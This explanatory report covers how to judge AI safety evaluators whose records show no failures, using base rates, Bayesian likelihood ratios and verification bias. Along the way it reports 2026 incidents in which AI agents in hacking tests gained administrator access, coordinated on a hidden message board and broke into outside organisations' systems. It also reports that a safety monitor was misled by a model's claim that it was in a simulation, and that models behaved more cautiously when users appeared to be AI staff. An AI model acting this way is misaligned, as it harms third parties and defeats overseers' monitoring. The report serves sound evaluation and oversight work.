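# How to judge the competence of AI safety evaluators when the failures they certify against are rare

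## What a safety verdict is and why a record without failures is hard to read

An AI safety evaluator examines an AI system to decide whether it is safe enough to train, use or release. The evaluator may be a person, team, organisation or AI system, and its conclusion is called a safety verdict. Some evaluators work for the developer, the company that builds the system, while outside evaluators are called auditors. Boards, customers and governments act on these verdicts but usually cannot repeat the examination, so they have to judge the evaluator instead.

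It is hard to judge safety evaluators by how their earlier verdicts turned out, because the failures that matter most are rare. When no failure occurs, a correct verdict looks the same as a lucky one.

An evaluator that has passed 40 systems with no known failures may be good at finding flaws and have passed only safe systems. Or all 40 systems may have been safe when they arrived, in which case an evaluator that approved every system without testing it would have the same record. Or some of the systems may have failed without anyone noticing or making the failure public. More than one of these explanations can be true, and only skill at finding flaws is a reason to trust the evaluator's next verdict.

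Some failures may be hidden. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the conduct of its AI agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". That number is one litigant's allegation, but anyone who had judged OpenAI's safety checks by the Hugging Face break-in alone would have considered far fewer incidents than Bonta alleged.

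### Who issues verdicts, and about what

Developers' own safety teams do much of the evaluating. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, also test models. Commercial firms sell assessments too. Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment company, offers accredited AI assurance, and its chief executive, Desai (2026), discusses who audits the auditors in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm has a commercial interest in that question. Some auditors work as individuals. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that he had audited around 30 AI companies, so a record of 40 verdicts is not small for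 this field.

Developers have also, for some time, brought in outside researchers to measure what a model can do and to look for loopholes the developer missed (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026) announced that four research organisations would work inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the terms narrower than OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The four organisations' assignments give a fair idea of how much the word "verdict" has to cover.

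*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes a plan to look for models that work covertly against their developer. A team of six will spend four months studying whether training gives models an incentive to subvert the mechanisms meant to align or control them, whether evaluations can elicit such subversion, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. A finding that subversion does not happen during internal use would be a clear example of a verdict that events could prove wrong.

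METR, a non-profit, will conduct two assessments around OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward), one of alignment and one of monitoring. Transluce, also a non-profit, will give a verdict on another evaluator's tests. According to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will spend six weeks examining how well OpenAI's own alignment evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the measure that determines the reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, which is closer to advice than to a verdict.

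Verdicts also differ in strength. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four "AI Assurance Levels". At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At the highest level, the auditor can rule out significant deception by the company. They put the best current practice at level one and considered levels three and four not yet feasible. They also warned that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it. So a verdict applies to a particular version of a system, a particular kind of flaw and a limited period.

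This report calls a verdict of "no unacceptable flaw found" a pass and a verdict of "unacceptable flaw found" a flag. A system is flawed if it has the kind of flaw the verdict was about, whether or not anyone has seen it. So an auditor who certifies that a developer followed its own safety procedures has made no mistake if the developer did follow them, even if the system turns out to be dangerous.

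### The four outcomes

A system is either flawed or not, and an evaluator judges it either safe or unsafe, so there are four possible outcomes. For illustration, suppose an evaluator examines 1,000 systems, 20 of which are flawed.

| | Flag | Pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not flawed | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

The base rate, π, is the share of examined systems that are flawed, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The detection rate, d, is the probability that the evaluator flags a flawed system, here 16 in 20, or 80%. In medicine this is called the sensitivity of a test. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the evaluator flags a system that is not flawed, here 49 in 980, or 5%. A miss is a pass given to a flawed system, and this evaluator made four.

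An evaluator's detection rate can fall even when the evaluator hasn't changed. In August 2026, as Krywko reported, Transluce found that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. Their answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work at an AI laboratory. The effects were small on average, but an evaluator who appears to work at one may be testing a model that behaves slightly better than it will for customers.

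An evaluator that passes every system would miss all 20 flawed ones but be right about the other 980, so 98% of its verdicts would be correct. The evaluator in the table is right about 16 flawed systems and 931 sound ones, which makes 94.7% of its verdicts correct. The evaluator that passes everything therefore scores higher, even though it detects no flaws. This happens whenever flaws are rare enough, because almost all the verdicts are then about sound systems, which an evaluator can pass without any skill.

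The residual risk is the probability that a system is flawed even though the evaluator passed it. It is still 2%, the same as the base rate, after a pass from the rubber stamp, but only 4 in 935, or about 0.4%, after a pass from the evaluator in the table. Competence depends on the false-alarm rate as well as the detection rate, since an evaluator that flags every system detects every flaw but is useless.

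In practice nobody has the table. An observer can count flags and passes, but which systems were flawed is the very thing in doubt, and a miss enters the count only if it comes to light. The probability that it does so within the period considered is the surfacing probability, written s. Out of N systems examined, the number of misses that become known is on average

N × π × (1 − d) × s.

Each explanation of the 40 quiet passes corresponds to one factor in this product. Safe systems mean a small π, a good evaluator means a small 1 − d, and hidden failures mean a small s. Very different situations can give the same result, as these three do for 1,000 systems:

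| Situation | Flawed systems | Misses | Surfacing probability | Known failures, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent evaluator (d = 80%) | 20 | 4 | 25% | 1 |
| Rubber stamp, very safe systems | 1 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Rubber stamp, hidden failures | 100 | 100 | 1% | 1 |

With 40 systems instead of 1,000, the average falls to 0.04 in every row, so the most likely outcome is no known failure in any row. A clean record is one in which no passed system is known to have failed.

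The only visible difference between the competent evaluator and the rubber stamps is that the competent one raised 65 flags. A clean record with no flags is an all-pass record, and it is harder to interpret than a clean record with flags. But flags help only to the extent that they were right, and an evaluator could raise 65 of them at random.

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change an observer's belief in a hypothesis. The prior is the probability the observer gives the hypothesis before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is the probability afterward. When both are expressed as odds, the posterior equals the prior multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under the alternative.

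Suppose the observer thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be the competent one in the table or a rubber stamp, so the prior odds of competence are 1 to 1. Then a system that the evaluator passed turns out to be flawed. A competent evaluator passes a flawed system with probability 0.2 and a rubber stamp does so with probability 1, so the likelihood ratio is 0.2. The odds of competence drop to 1 to 5, which is a probability of 17%.

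With a surfacing probability of 25%, nothing goes visibly wrong after 934 of the competent evaluator's 935 passes and 995 of the rubber stamp's 1,000. The likelihood ratio for one such quiet pass is about 1.004, which raises the probability that the evaluator is competent from 50% to only 50.1%. One exposed miss lowers that probability by 33 percentage points.

### The laws and the accord

Until recently, few people outside the laboratories needed to make this kind of judgment. That changed in 2026, when lawmakers began writing rules that rely on evaluators. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, nearly 30 countries have backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation. In the United States, leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September. It is voluntary, but OpenAI has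 cited it as a commitment to independent assessments of its safety controls. Illinois has passed a law requiring audits.

California has gone furthest in regulating evaluators. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, which Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explained. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell audits of compliance with the state's AI laws. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, the "independent verification organisation", for auditors who demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. An executive order of 18 September brought several deadlines forward, and the criteria for the credential are now due by 1 May 2027.

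Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. But if someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer had one under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A pass may therefore have some influence on the case regardless of how competent the auditor was.

The same order convened four outside experts to advise on stronger rules. The state's Government Operations Agency consulted them in preparing its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published on 16 November according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The Governor of California presented it two days later in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The report mainly proposes that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The proposals are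 not binding until the legislature acts, and its members can introduce bills from 7 December.

The recommendations listed in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* include cutting the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and protecting whistleblowers who are contractors or former employees. Both should help reveal misses. The state would also license auditors and could revoke the licence of any that lacked independence or technical expertise.

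Officials with that power would have to tell a competent evaluator from an incompetent one, and the paperwork required under existing laws won't help them much. To register, an auditor supplies contact details, certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. A credentialed organisation must report each year on its methods, governance and funding. Neither set of requirements, as Mondaq describes them, includes how many of the auditor's past passes turned out to be wrong.

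## Turn past verdicts into a record that can be scored

Anyone who wants to know how many of an evaluator's passes were wrong has to put the record together themselves. The procedure has five steps:

1. List every verdict the evaluator has issued, including unpublished ones if the evaluator or its clients will share them.
2. Restate each verdict as a claim that could prove false.
3. Specify the failure the claim is about, the conditions it covers and how long it holds.
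4. Record how closely anyone looked for that failure afterwards.
5. Have someone other than the evaluator decide whether the claim was true.

A scorer who already knows what happened may word the claim to fit the outcome, so the scorer should complete steps two and three before seeing it. With old verdicts, one person can restate the claims from the original documents while another collects the outcomes.

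Even a list of past verdicts is hard to complete. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and counted 519, of which 68% were internal. A list compiled from system cards leaves out anything the developer chose not to cite. It also leaves out everyday safety verdicts, such as decisions on whether a risky test may continue.

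OpenAI's staff made one of these decisions shortly before the break-in at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool detected something scanning the company's research network on 27 June 2026. Responders traced the scan to AI agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents were using Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, to leave each other messages and reach other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

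An assessor can score that advice by restating it as "if this run continues, the agents will not take control of any OpenAI system". The claim covers OpenAI's research network, with some safeguards switched off, for the rest of the run. People looked closely soon afterwards, because Artifactory failed on 4 July and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access. The agents had first gained it on 26 June, so the claim was already false when the staff gave their advice, and the advice counts as a miss.

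A more lenient scorer might restate it as "this run will not lead to an attack on Hugging Face". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the attack began with runs OpenAI launched from 7 July, so that claim may well be true. Since the score depends on the wording, the record should show the original verdict beside the restated claim.

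### Vague verdicts need a threshold

Many verdicts are too vague to restate without adding something. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same Anthropic model with different safeguards, and share a system card. In the summary of an early version of the card, Anthropic described the alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developer's intentions, as "low". Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match a later section. In the card for the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm "low rather than very low" because that summer's incidents had made the company less certain.

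No single event would show whether a risk was low or very low. A scorable verdict needs thresholds for both the severity and the probability of harm, as in "There is less than a 1% chance that misalignment in this model causes $1 billion of damage within a year." If the evaluator gave no probability, the scorer can still set a severity threshold and check whether any harm that severe occurred.

An evaluator who "cannot rule out" a danger is right whatever happens, so the scorer can classify that verdict by the advice that came with it. The verdict counts as a flag if the evaluator called for more safeguards or a delay, and as a pass if the evaluator let the release go ahead unchanged.

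A verdict that compares a model with earlier ones can be scored only against a baseline. Anthropic judged the overall risk from Claude Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models", and its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, reported "no new concerning alignment properties". To score the Opus 5 verdict, someone has to list the concerning properties that earlier models already had.

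### Passed systems get less checking

People have more reason to investigate a system that an evaluator flagged than one that passed, so mistaken passes may go unnoticed. Medicine has the same problem. Doctors may biopsy most patients who test positive for a disease but few who test negative, so many of the cases that the test missed are never counted. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for it in 1983.

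Take again the evaluator that examined 1,000 systems, flagged 16 of the 20 flawed ones and passed the other four. Suppose reviewers thoroughly examine all 65 systems it flagged and a random quarter of the 935 it passed. On average, they will find the 16 flaws it caught and one of the four it missed, so its detection rate will appear to be 16 in 17, or 94%, although it is really 80%. Its false-alarm rate will appear to be 17% instead of 5%, because the reviewers will see all 49 false alarms but only about 233 of the 931 sound systems it passed.

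The correction uses the misses found among the checked passes to estimate the number among all passes. If people checked a quarter of the passes and found one miss, the best estimate is four misses in total, which brings the detection rate back to 16 in 20.

This works only if the checked passes resemble the unchecked ones. A random sample makes that likely, but waiting for failures to reach the news does not. The sample also has to contain a miss. A random quarter of the passes has about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of containing none of the four misses. The detection rate then appears to be 100%, and the correction doesn't change it because it multiplies zero misses by four.

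Failures can go unseen for months when nobody checks for them. After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. It found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had found all three incidents by the next day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It managed to contact two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

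Until 23 July those runs looked clean, although about one in 23,500 had ended in a break-in. A scandal at another company prompted a one-day search that found the break-ins.

The first search also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

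That is much better evidence than silence, but a search can also miss failures. When Anthropic tried one of its regular AI monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The monitor had accepted Mythos 5's written claim that it was in a simulation. With the model's reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. A record should therefore include what someone searched, how they searched it, and what they found.

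Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate licensed outside verifiers, argued in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these failures "only because the companies involved chose to tell us". That is true of Anthropic's incidents but less true of OpenAI's, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone connected it to OpenAI's agents.

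### Fixes remove the evidence for a flag

Flags are hard to score for a different reason. If an evaluator finds a flaw and the developer removes it before release, the failure never happens, so someone counting failures can't tell the correct flag from a false alarm.

How often this happens depends on how often developers act on evaluators' findings. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of those (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. That leaves 25 findings for which an outsider can point to a fix that may have prevented the failure.

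The other 154 are ambiguous. The study counted a response only if the company publicly attributed a particular measure, such as a new safeguard, to the finding. When no failure follows one of these flags, the evaluator may have been wrong, the company may have fixed the flaw without announcing it, or the failure may still happen. Government files will seldom show which explanation is right, since the researchers found only one case in which a finding led to binding action.

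The solution is to test the version that the evaluator flagged. A developer can keep a copy and let a second examiner look for the flaw in it. OpenAI moved its copies of the models involved in the Hugging Face break-in into restricted storage instead of deleting them, so they can still be tested this way. Anthropic has done something similar with Mythos 5, running it through 150 simulated versions of the hacking exercise. In 82% of them, the model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system.

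If the examiner finds the flaw in the old version, the evaluator was right to flag it, even though the released version never failed. If nobody kept the old version, the scorer should mark the flag as unresolved. A decision to let the changed system run counts as a new verdict.

### The judges may disagree

Having someone else judge the outcome helps only if that person can find out what was true. When a model breaks into a company, the logs usually show what it did, but they show less clearly whether it was at fault.

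In July, Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to a configuration error. The prompts had told the models that they had no internet access, and the models treated real targets as part of the exercise. Anthropic considered this closer to an operational failure than to misalignment. It revised that view in September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript with clearer signs that the target was real. The model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited the task. It added that its researchers sometimes disagreed about questions such as what it means for a model to hold a belief.

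Counting how often two judges agree can hide this kind of disagreement when flaws are rare. Suppose each judge calls 95% of systems sound, choosing at random. They will still agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two judges agree on 95% of the systems, κ is (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement.

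*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers about evaluating AI agents and found that 26 reported no measure of agreement corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of problem, so the share may differ in the field as a whole. He proposed a minimum of 0.80 on a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, for scores that decide whether a system is deployed. He also warned that judges who all see the same distorted evidence can agree and still be wrong.

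Automated judges can mislabel behavior when their criteria are too narrow. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave AI agents arithmetic problems and a calculator that sometimes returned wrong numbers. A detector counted a result as checked only if the agent repeated the calculation. Agents often corrected a wrong number without repeating the calculation, and the detector recorded no check. When people reviewed the detector's labels, agreement was low (κ = 0.29).

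The researchers recommend storing each label with the evidence behind it, whether the question applied to that run, whether something cut the run short, and any human correction. A record of safety verdicts can use the same fields. If two judges still disagree, the scorer should keep both answers and check whether the evaluator's record looks different depending on which answer is used.

Outside judges also depend on what the developer lets them see. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They took no payment, although they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. With this access, they established that roughly 1,200 agents had used a secret message board and that about 700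 of them had joined the attack. The permitted dates excluded the training runs in May, when agents first built such a board.

METR has since called for wider powers that would let investigators search training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR's agreement with Anthropic already gives it eight weeks, which the two can extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

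### Six verdicts from 2026

The table applies the procedure to six verdicts relevant to these incidents. Some of the scores are provisional because METR has yet to settle the Anthropic cases.

| Verdict | Restated claim | What happened | Who settled it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff, 27 June: no need to stop the run | The agents will not take control of an OpenAI system | They already had administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI | Contradicted |
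| OpenAI, 7 July: tests resume after fixes | The agents cannot reach the open internet | They were online on 8 July and attacked Hugging Face from 11 July | OpenAI and METR | Contradicted |
| Anthropic, June: alignment risk of Mythos 5 "very low" | Misalignment in Mythos 5 will not cause a catastrophe | It broke into a security company's systems, with no catastrophe | Anthropic | Not contradicted |
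| Anthropic, 24 July: Opus 5 has "no new concerning alignment properties" | Opus 5 has no dangerous tendency that earlier models lacked | Severely harmful actions in 31% of simulated runs, against 39% for Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Not contradicted |
| Anthropic, 30 July: incidents closer to an operational failure | Misalignment was not a major cause | Anthropic later found recklessness and biased reasoning | Anthropic | Contradicted in part |
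| Anthropic on Mythos Preview: its standards would not suffice for more capable models | A more capable model will expose serious weaknesses in Anthropic's processes | A misconfigured test went unnoticed, and audits gave no warning about Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Flag borne out, but very broad |

OpenAI's decision on 7 July to block the route it knew about and restart the tests counts as a pass, whether or not anyone wrote "this is safe". Within a day, agents had found another route. In late May, some staff had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described it as one of several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. An observation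 is not a verdict, so the staff who saw the activity in May earn neither a hit nor a miss.

The "very low" rating for Mythos 5 shows how much the third step matters. The rating stands if the failure is defined as a catastrophe, but if it is defined as any break-in at an outside organisation, Mythos 5 had the flaw and the rating was a miss. The score also depends on the conditions the rating covers. The model was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released products, and the company's tests suggest that those would have blocked the attack. The incident is therefore weak evidence about a pass that covers only the released product.

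Anthropic's tests before release also did not include the situation that led to the break-ins, a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within its limits. The company's earlier system cards had described milder forms of the same behaviour, so the tests covered the tendency but not the circumstances in which it became dangerous.

Silence of this kind should not count as a miss, because an evaluator who examined only biological risks, for example, made no claim about break-ins. The scorer should record coverage separately, as the share of known failures that the evaluator had examined. Otherwise, an evaluator could get a perfect score by examining only things that never fail, even though its coverage would be zero.

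At least one outside assessment seems to have covered this kind of failure. According to SuanNi's summary in *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR warned in a report on frontier risks that AI agents could secretly start limited "rogue deployments". If that term covers hundreds of agents using a hidden message board to organise an attack, the Hugging Face break-in confirmed the warning. A scorer would need METR's own definition to decide.

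These six rows do not give a miss rate for either company. OpenAI published its decisions of 27 June and 7 July because they preceded a disaster. Its staff may have let many other tests continue without harm, and those decisions would belong in the same record.

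## Calculate what a record without failures shows

Many evaluators' records will contain no known failures even after someone has scored every verdict. How much such a record should change an observer's opinion depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a competent evaluator would produce that record divided by the probability that an incompetent one would.

Take again the evaluator with 40 systems and no known failures. Suppose that 2% of the systems it examines are flawed (π = 0.02) and that half of all misses become known (s = 0.5). The evaluator is either competent and flags 90% of flawed systems (d = 0.9), or a rubber stamp that flags none (d = 0). These values are invented for illustration. For now, assume that neither kind of evaluator raises false alarms and that the systems are independent, so a flaw or miss in one doesn't change the chance of a flaw or miss in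 another. Correlated verdicts would contain less information.

If 2% of systems are flawed, a set of 40 includes 0.8 flawed ones on average and has a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including none. In that case, even a perfect evaluator would have had nothing to find, so 40 verdicts can provide little evidence of skill.

### No known failures

Suppose first that the observer knows the evaluator examined 40 systems and that none of those it passed is known to have failed, but doesn't know how many it flagged. Customers often don't know this number, because they see the products a developer released but not the ones it held back.

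Each system adds a known failure to the record with probability π(1 − d)s, so the chance that it does not is

1 − π(1 − d)s.

The chance that one system has no failure is 1 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.999 for the competent evaluator and 1 − 0.02 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.99 for the rubber stamp. Since the systems are independent, the chance of 40 in a row without a failure is 0.999⁴⁰, or 96%, for the competent evaluator and 0.99⁴⁰, or 67%, for the rubber stamp. The likelihood ratio is about 1.44. An observer who began with even odds should now put the chance that the evaluator is competent at 59%.

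A perfect evaluator would do hardly better, with a ratio of 1.49, because an evaluator who approves everything has a two-in-three chance of the same record. It takes 255 systems to reach a ratio of 10, which would raise a 50% probability to 91%. Maurice Chiodo's 30 or so audits are about an eighth of that number. If only one miss in ten surfaces, reaching the same ratio takes 1,278 systems.

### No flags either

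Now suppose the observer learns that the evaluator passed all 40 systems. Each system can fit this all-pass record in two ways. It may be sound, which has probability 1 − π. Or it may be flawed, in which case the evaluator must have missed the flaw and the miss must have stayed hidden. Adding the two gives

1 − π + π(1 − d)(1 − s).

The probability of passing a single system is 0.981 for the competent evaluator and 0.99 for the rubber stamp. The probability of passing all 40 systems is therefore 46% for the competent evaluator and 67% for the rubber stamp, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.69. The all-pass record counts slightly against competence, lowering a 50% prior probability that the evaluator is competent to 41%.

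The extra information reverses the result because a rubber stamp never raises flags, whereas a competent evaluator probably would have raised some. A competent evaluator flags an average of 0.72 systems in every 40. Given a clean record, the chance that it raised no flags is 48%, so the figure falls from 1.44 to 1.44 × 0.48 = 0.69.

Under these assumptions, a higher detection rate never makes an all-pass record more probable, because d appears in the formula only in the factor (1 − d). Both evaluators pass every sound system, so they differ only on flawed ones. A flawed system fits the record only if the evaluator misses the flaw, and a poor evaluator misses flaws more often.

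If every miss surfaces, an all-pass record without failures shows that all 40 systems were sound. Both evaluators had a 45% chance of receiving 40 sound systems, so the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. The table shows how the ratio for 40 systems changes with the surfacing probability.

| Surfacing probability | Ratio if flags are unknown | Ratio if there were no flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.07 | 1.00 |
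| 50% | 1.44 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 1.07 | 0.52 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.48 |

None of these ratios is large, so an all-pass record doesn't justify either dismissing an evaluator as a rubber stamp or hiring it.

### What false alarms change

Real evaluators do raise false alarms. If they do so at a rate f, the chance that a system fits an all-pass record becomes

(1 − π)(1 − f) + π(1 − d)(1 − s).

Suppose the competent evaluator has a false-alarm rate of 5%. It then has only a 6% chance of passing 40 systems in a row with no known failure, against 67% for the rubber stamp. The rubber stamp is therefore about 11 times as likely to produce such a record. So if an evaluator that normally raises false alarms suddenly stops, it may no longer be testing.

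If the alternative is instead an evaluator that flags 5% of systems at random, an all-pass record favours a competent evaluator with no false alarms by about 5.4 to 1. Whether the record is evidence of competence therefore depends on which kind of incompetence the observer is worried about.

False alarms also make flags less informative. If there were none, a single flag would prove that the evaluator was not a rubber stamp. The share of systems an evaluator flags is πd + (1 − π)f. *A Bayesian Approach to Latent Class Modeling* uses the same formula, in different symbols, to estimate from medical databases how common schizophrenia is. The competent evaluator with 5% false alarms flags 6.7% of systems and the random one flags 5%, so an unchecked flag favours competence by only 1.34 to 1. An evaluator that detected nothing but raised false alarms on 6.8% of sound systems would also flag 6.7%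 of all systems.

### When the base rate is unknown

So far we have assumed the observer knows that 2% of systems are flawed. In reality, the observer has to estimate both the base rate of flaws and the evaluator's detection rate from the same record. Suppose the base rate is either 0.1% or 10% and the detection rate is either 0 or 90%, with all four combinations equally likely at first. The surfacing probability is still 50%, and there are no false alarms. The evaluator then passes 40 systems, and no failure becomes known.

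| Base rate | Detection rate | Probability of this record | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 98.0% | 25% | 46.9% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 96.3% | 25% | 46.1% |
| 10% | 0 | 12.9% | 25% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 90% | 1.8% | 25% | 0.9% |

The last column is each probability in the third column divided by the sum of all four. Belief in the low base rate rises from 50% to about 93%, and belief in competence falls from 50% to about 47%, though these numbers depend on the priors.

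Nearly all the information in this record is about the systems rather than the evaluator's competence. If the base rate were 10%, there would probably have been a flag or a known failure by now. At a base rate of 0.1%, both evaluators would almost certainly have produced this record, so it hardly distinguishes them. A record ten times as long would make the low base rate practically certain, but the probability that the evaluator is competent would still be about 46%.

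An observer may therefore have good reason to trust the next system more and the evaluator slightly less. The record lowers the estimated chance that the next system is flawed from about 5% to 0.8%, even before the evaluator examines it. But that estimate holds only if the next system is like the previous 40. If it is much more capable, or comes from a less careful developer, it may be more likely to be flawed, and the record gives little reason to think the evaluator would notice a flaw.

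Medical statisticians face a similar problem when they have no gold standard, which is a reliable way to find out who really has a disease. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* explains that with only one test there are more unknowns than observations, so the estimated accuracy depends heavily on the prior. It recommends using at least two tests. Even two may not be enough. According to *A Bayesian framework for estimating the incremental value of a diagnostic test*, with two tests there are five unknowns (the prevalence and two kinds of accuracy for each test) but only three independent pieces of data, so the statistician needs outside information about at least two of the unknowns.

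The closest medical parallel to unchecked passes is in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2014), which considers patients who test negative on two tests and whose true condition nobody verifies. A statistician cannot determine from the data how many of those patients have the disease without adding assumptions.

Data from groups with different base rates can help estimate a detection rate, but this takes many samples. In simulations of a tuberculosis test for cattle, *Evaluating Diagnostic Tests With Near-Perfect Specificity* combined two populations with different rates of the disease. It took about 50,000 samples to estimate a 70% detection rate to within roughly 5 percentage points, which is far more than the number of systems any evaluator of frontier AI has examined.

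### Confirmed flags and surfaced misses

Systems whose flaws have come to light are much more informative. An evaluator might be a strong one that detects 90% of flaws or a weak one that detects 20%. If it flags a system and someone confirms the flaw, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.2, or 4.5 to 1 in favour of the evaluator being strong. If it passes a system and the flaw comes to light, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.1, or 8 to 1 in favour of it being weak. From even odds, one confirmed flag raises the probability that the evaluator is strong to 82%, and one such miss lowers it to 11%.

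Neither ratio depends on the base rate, which multiplies both probabilities equally and cancels out. The surfacing probability also cancels if it is the same for both evaluators. It may not be, since a good evaluator's misses could be subtler and take longer to surface.

If the base rate is 2% and half of misses surface, 40 passes with no flags and no known failures give a likelihood ratio of 0.75 between the stronger and the weaker of these two evaluators, which favours the weaker one. Two confirmed flags would more than offset one surfaced miss. If the observer doesn't know how many systems were flagged, offsetting that miss takes 296 examined systems with no known failure. If the observer knows that none were flagged, no number of passes can offset it, because each pass with no known failure is slight evidence for the weaker evaluator.

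These cases are rare, so waiting for them takes a long time. The better evaluator correctly flags about one system in 56, and the weaker one misses a problem that later comes to light in about one system in 125.

### The rule of three

Another way to use a record without failures is to ask how high the failure rate could be. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 5% and take logarithms:

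n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", a 1983 paper by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand, popularised it. The 95% is how often the method works. If the true rate were above 3/n, a record with no failures would occur less than 5% of the time.

During the boom in keyhole surgery, some surgeons were reporting no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons of the rule, recommended it for such claims and considered it accurate enough for more than 30 patients. When a study records no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends also asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, and how many patients they followed and for how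 long.

For 40 passes, the rule gives an upper limit of 7.5% on the rate of known failures, and the exact calculation gives 7.2%. If only half of misses become known, the limit on the rate of flawed systems among the passes is about twice as high, at 14%. But the base rate in the example was only 2%, so even an evaluator that passed every system would have a flaw rate of about 2% among its passes. The limit is correct, but it doesn't help distinguish a good evaluator from a useless one.

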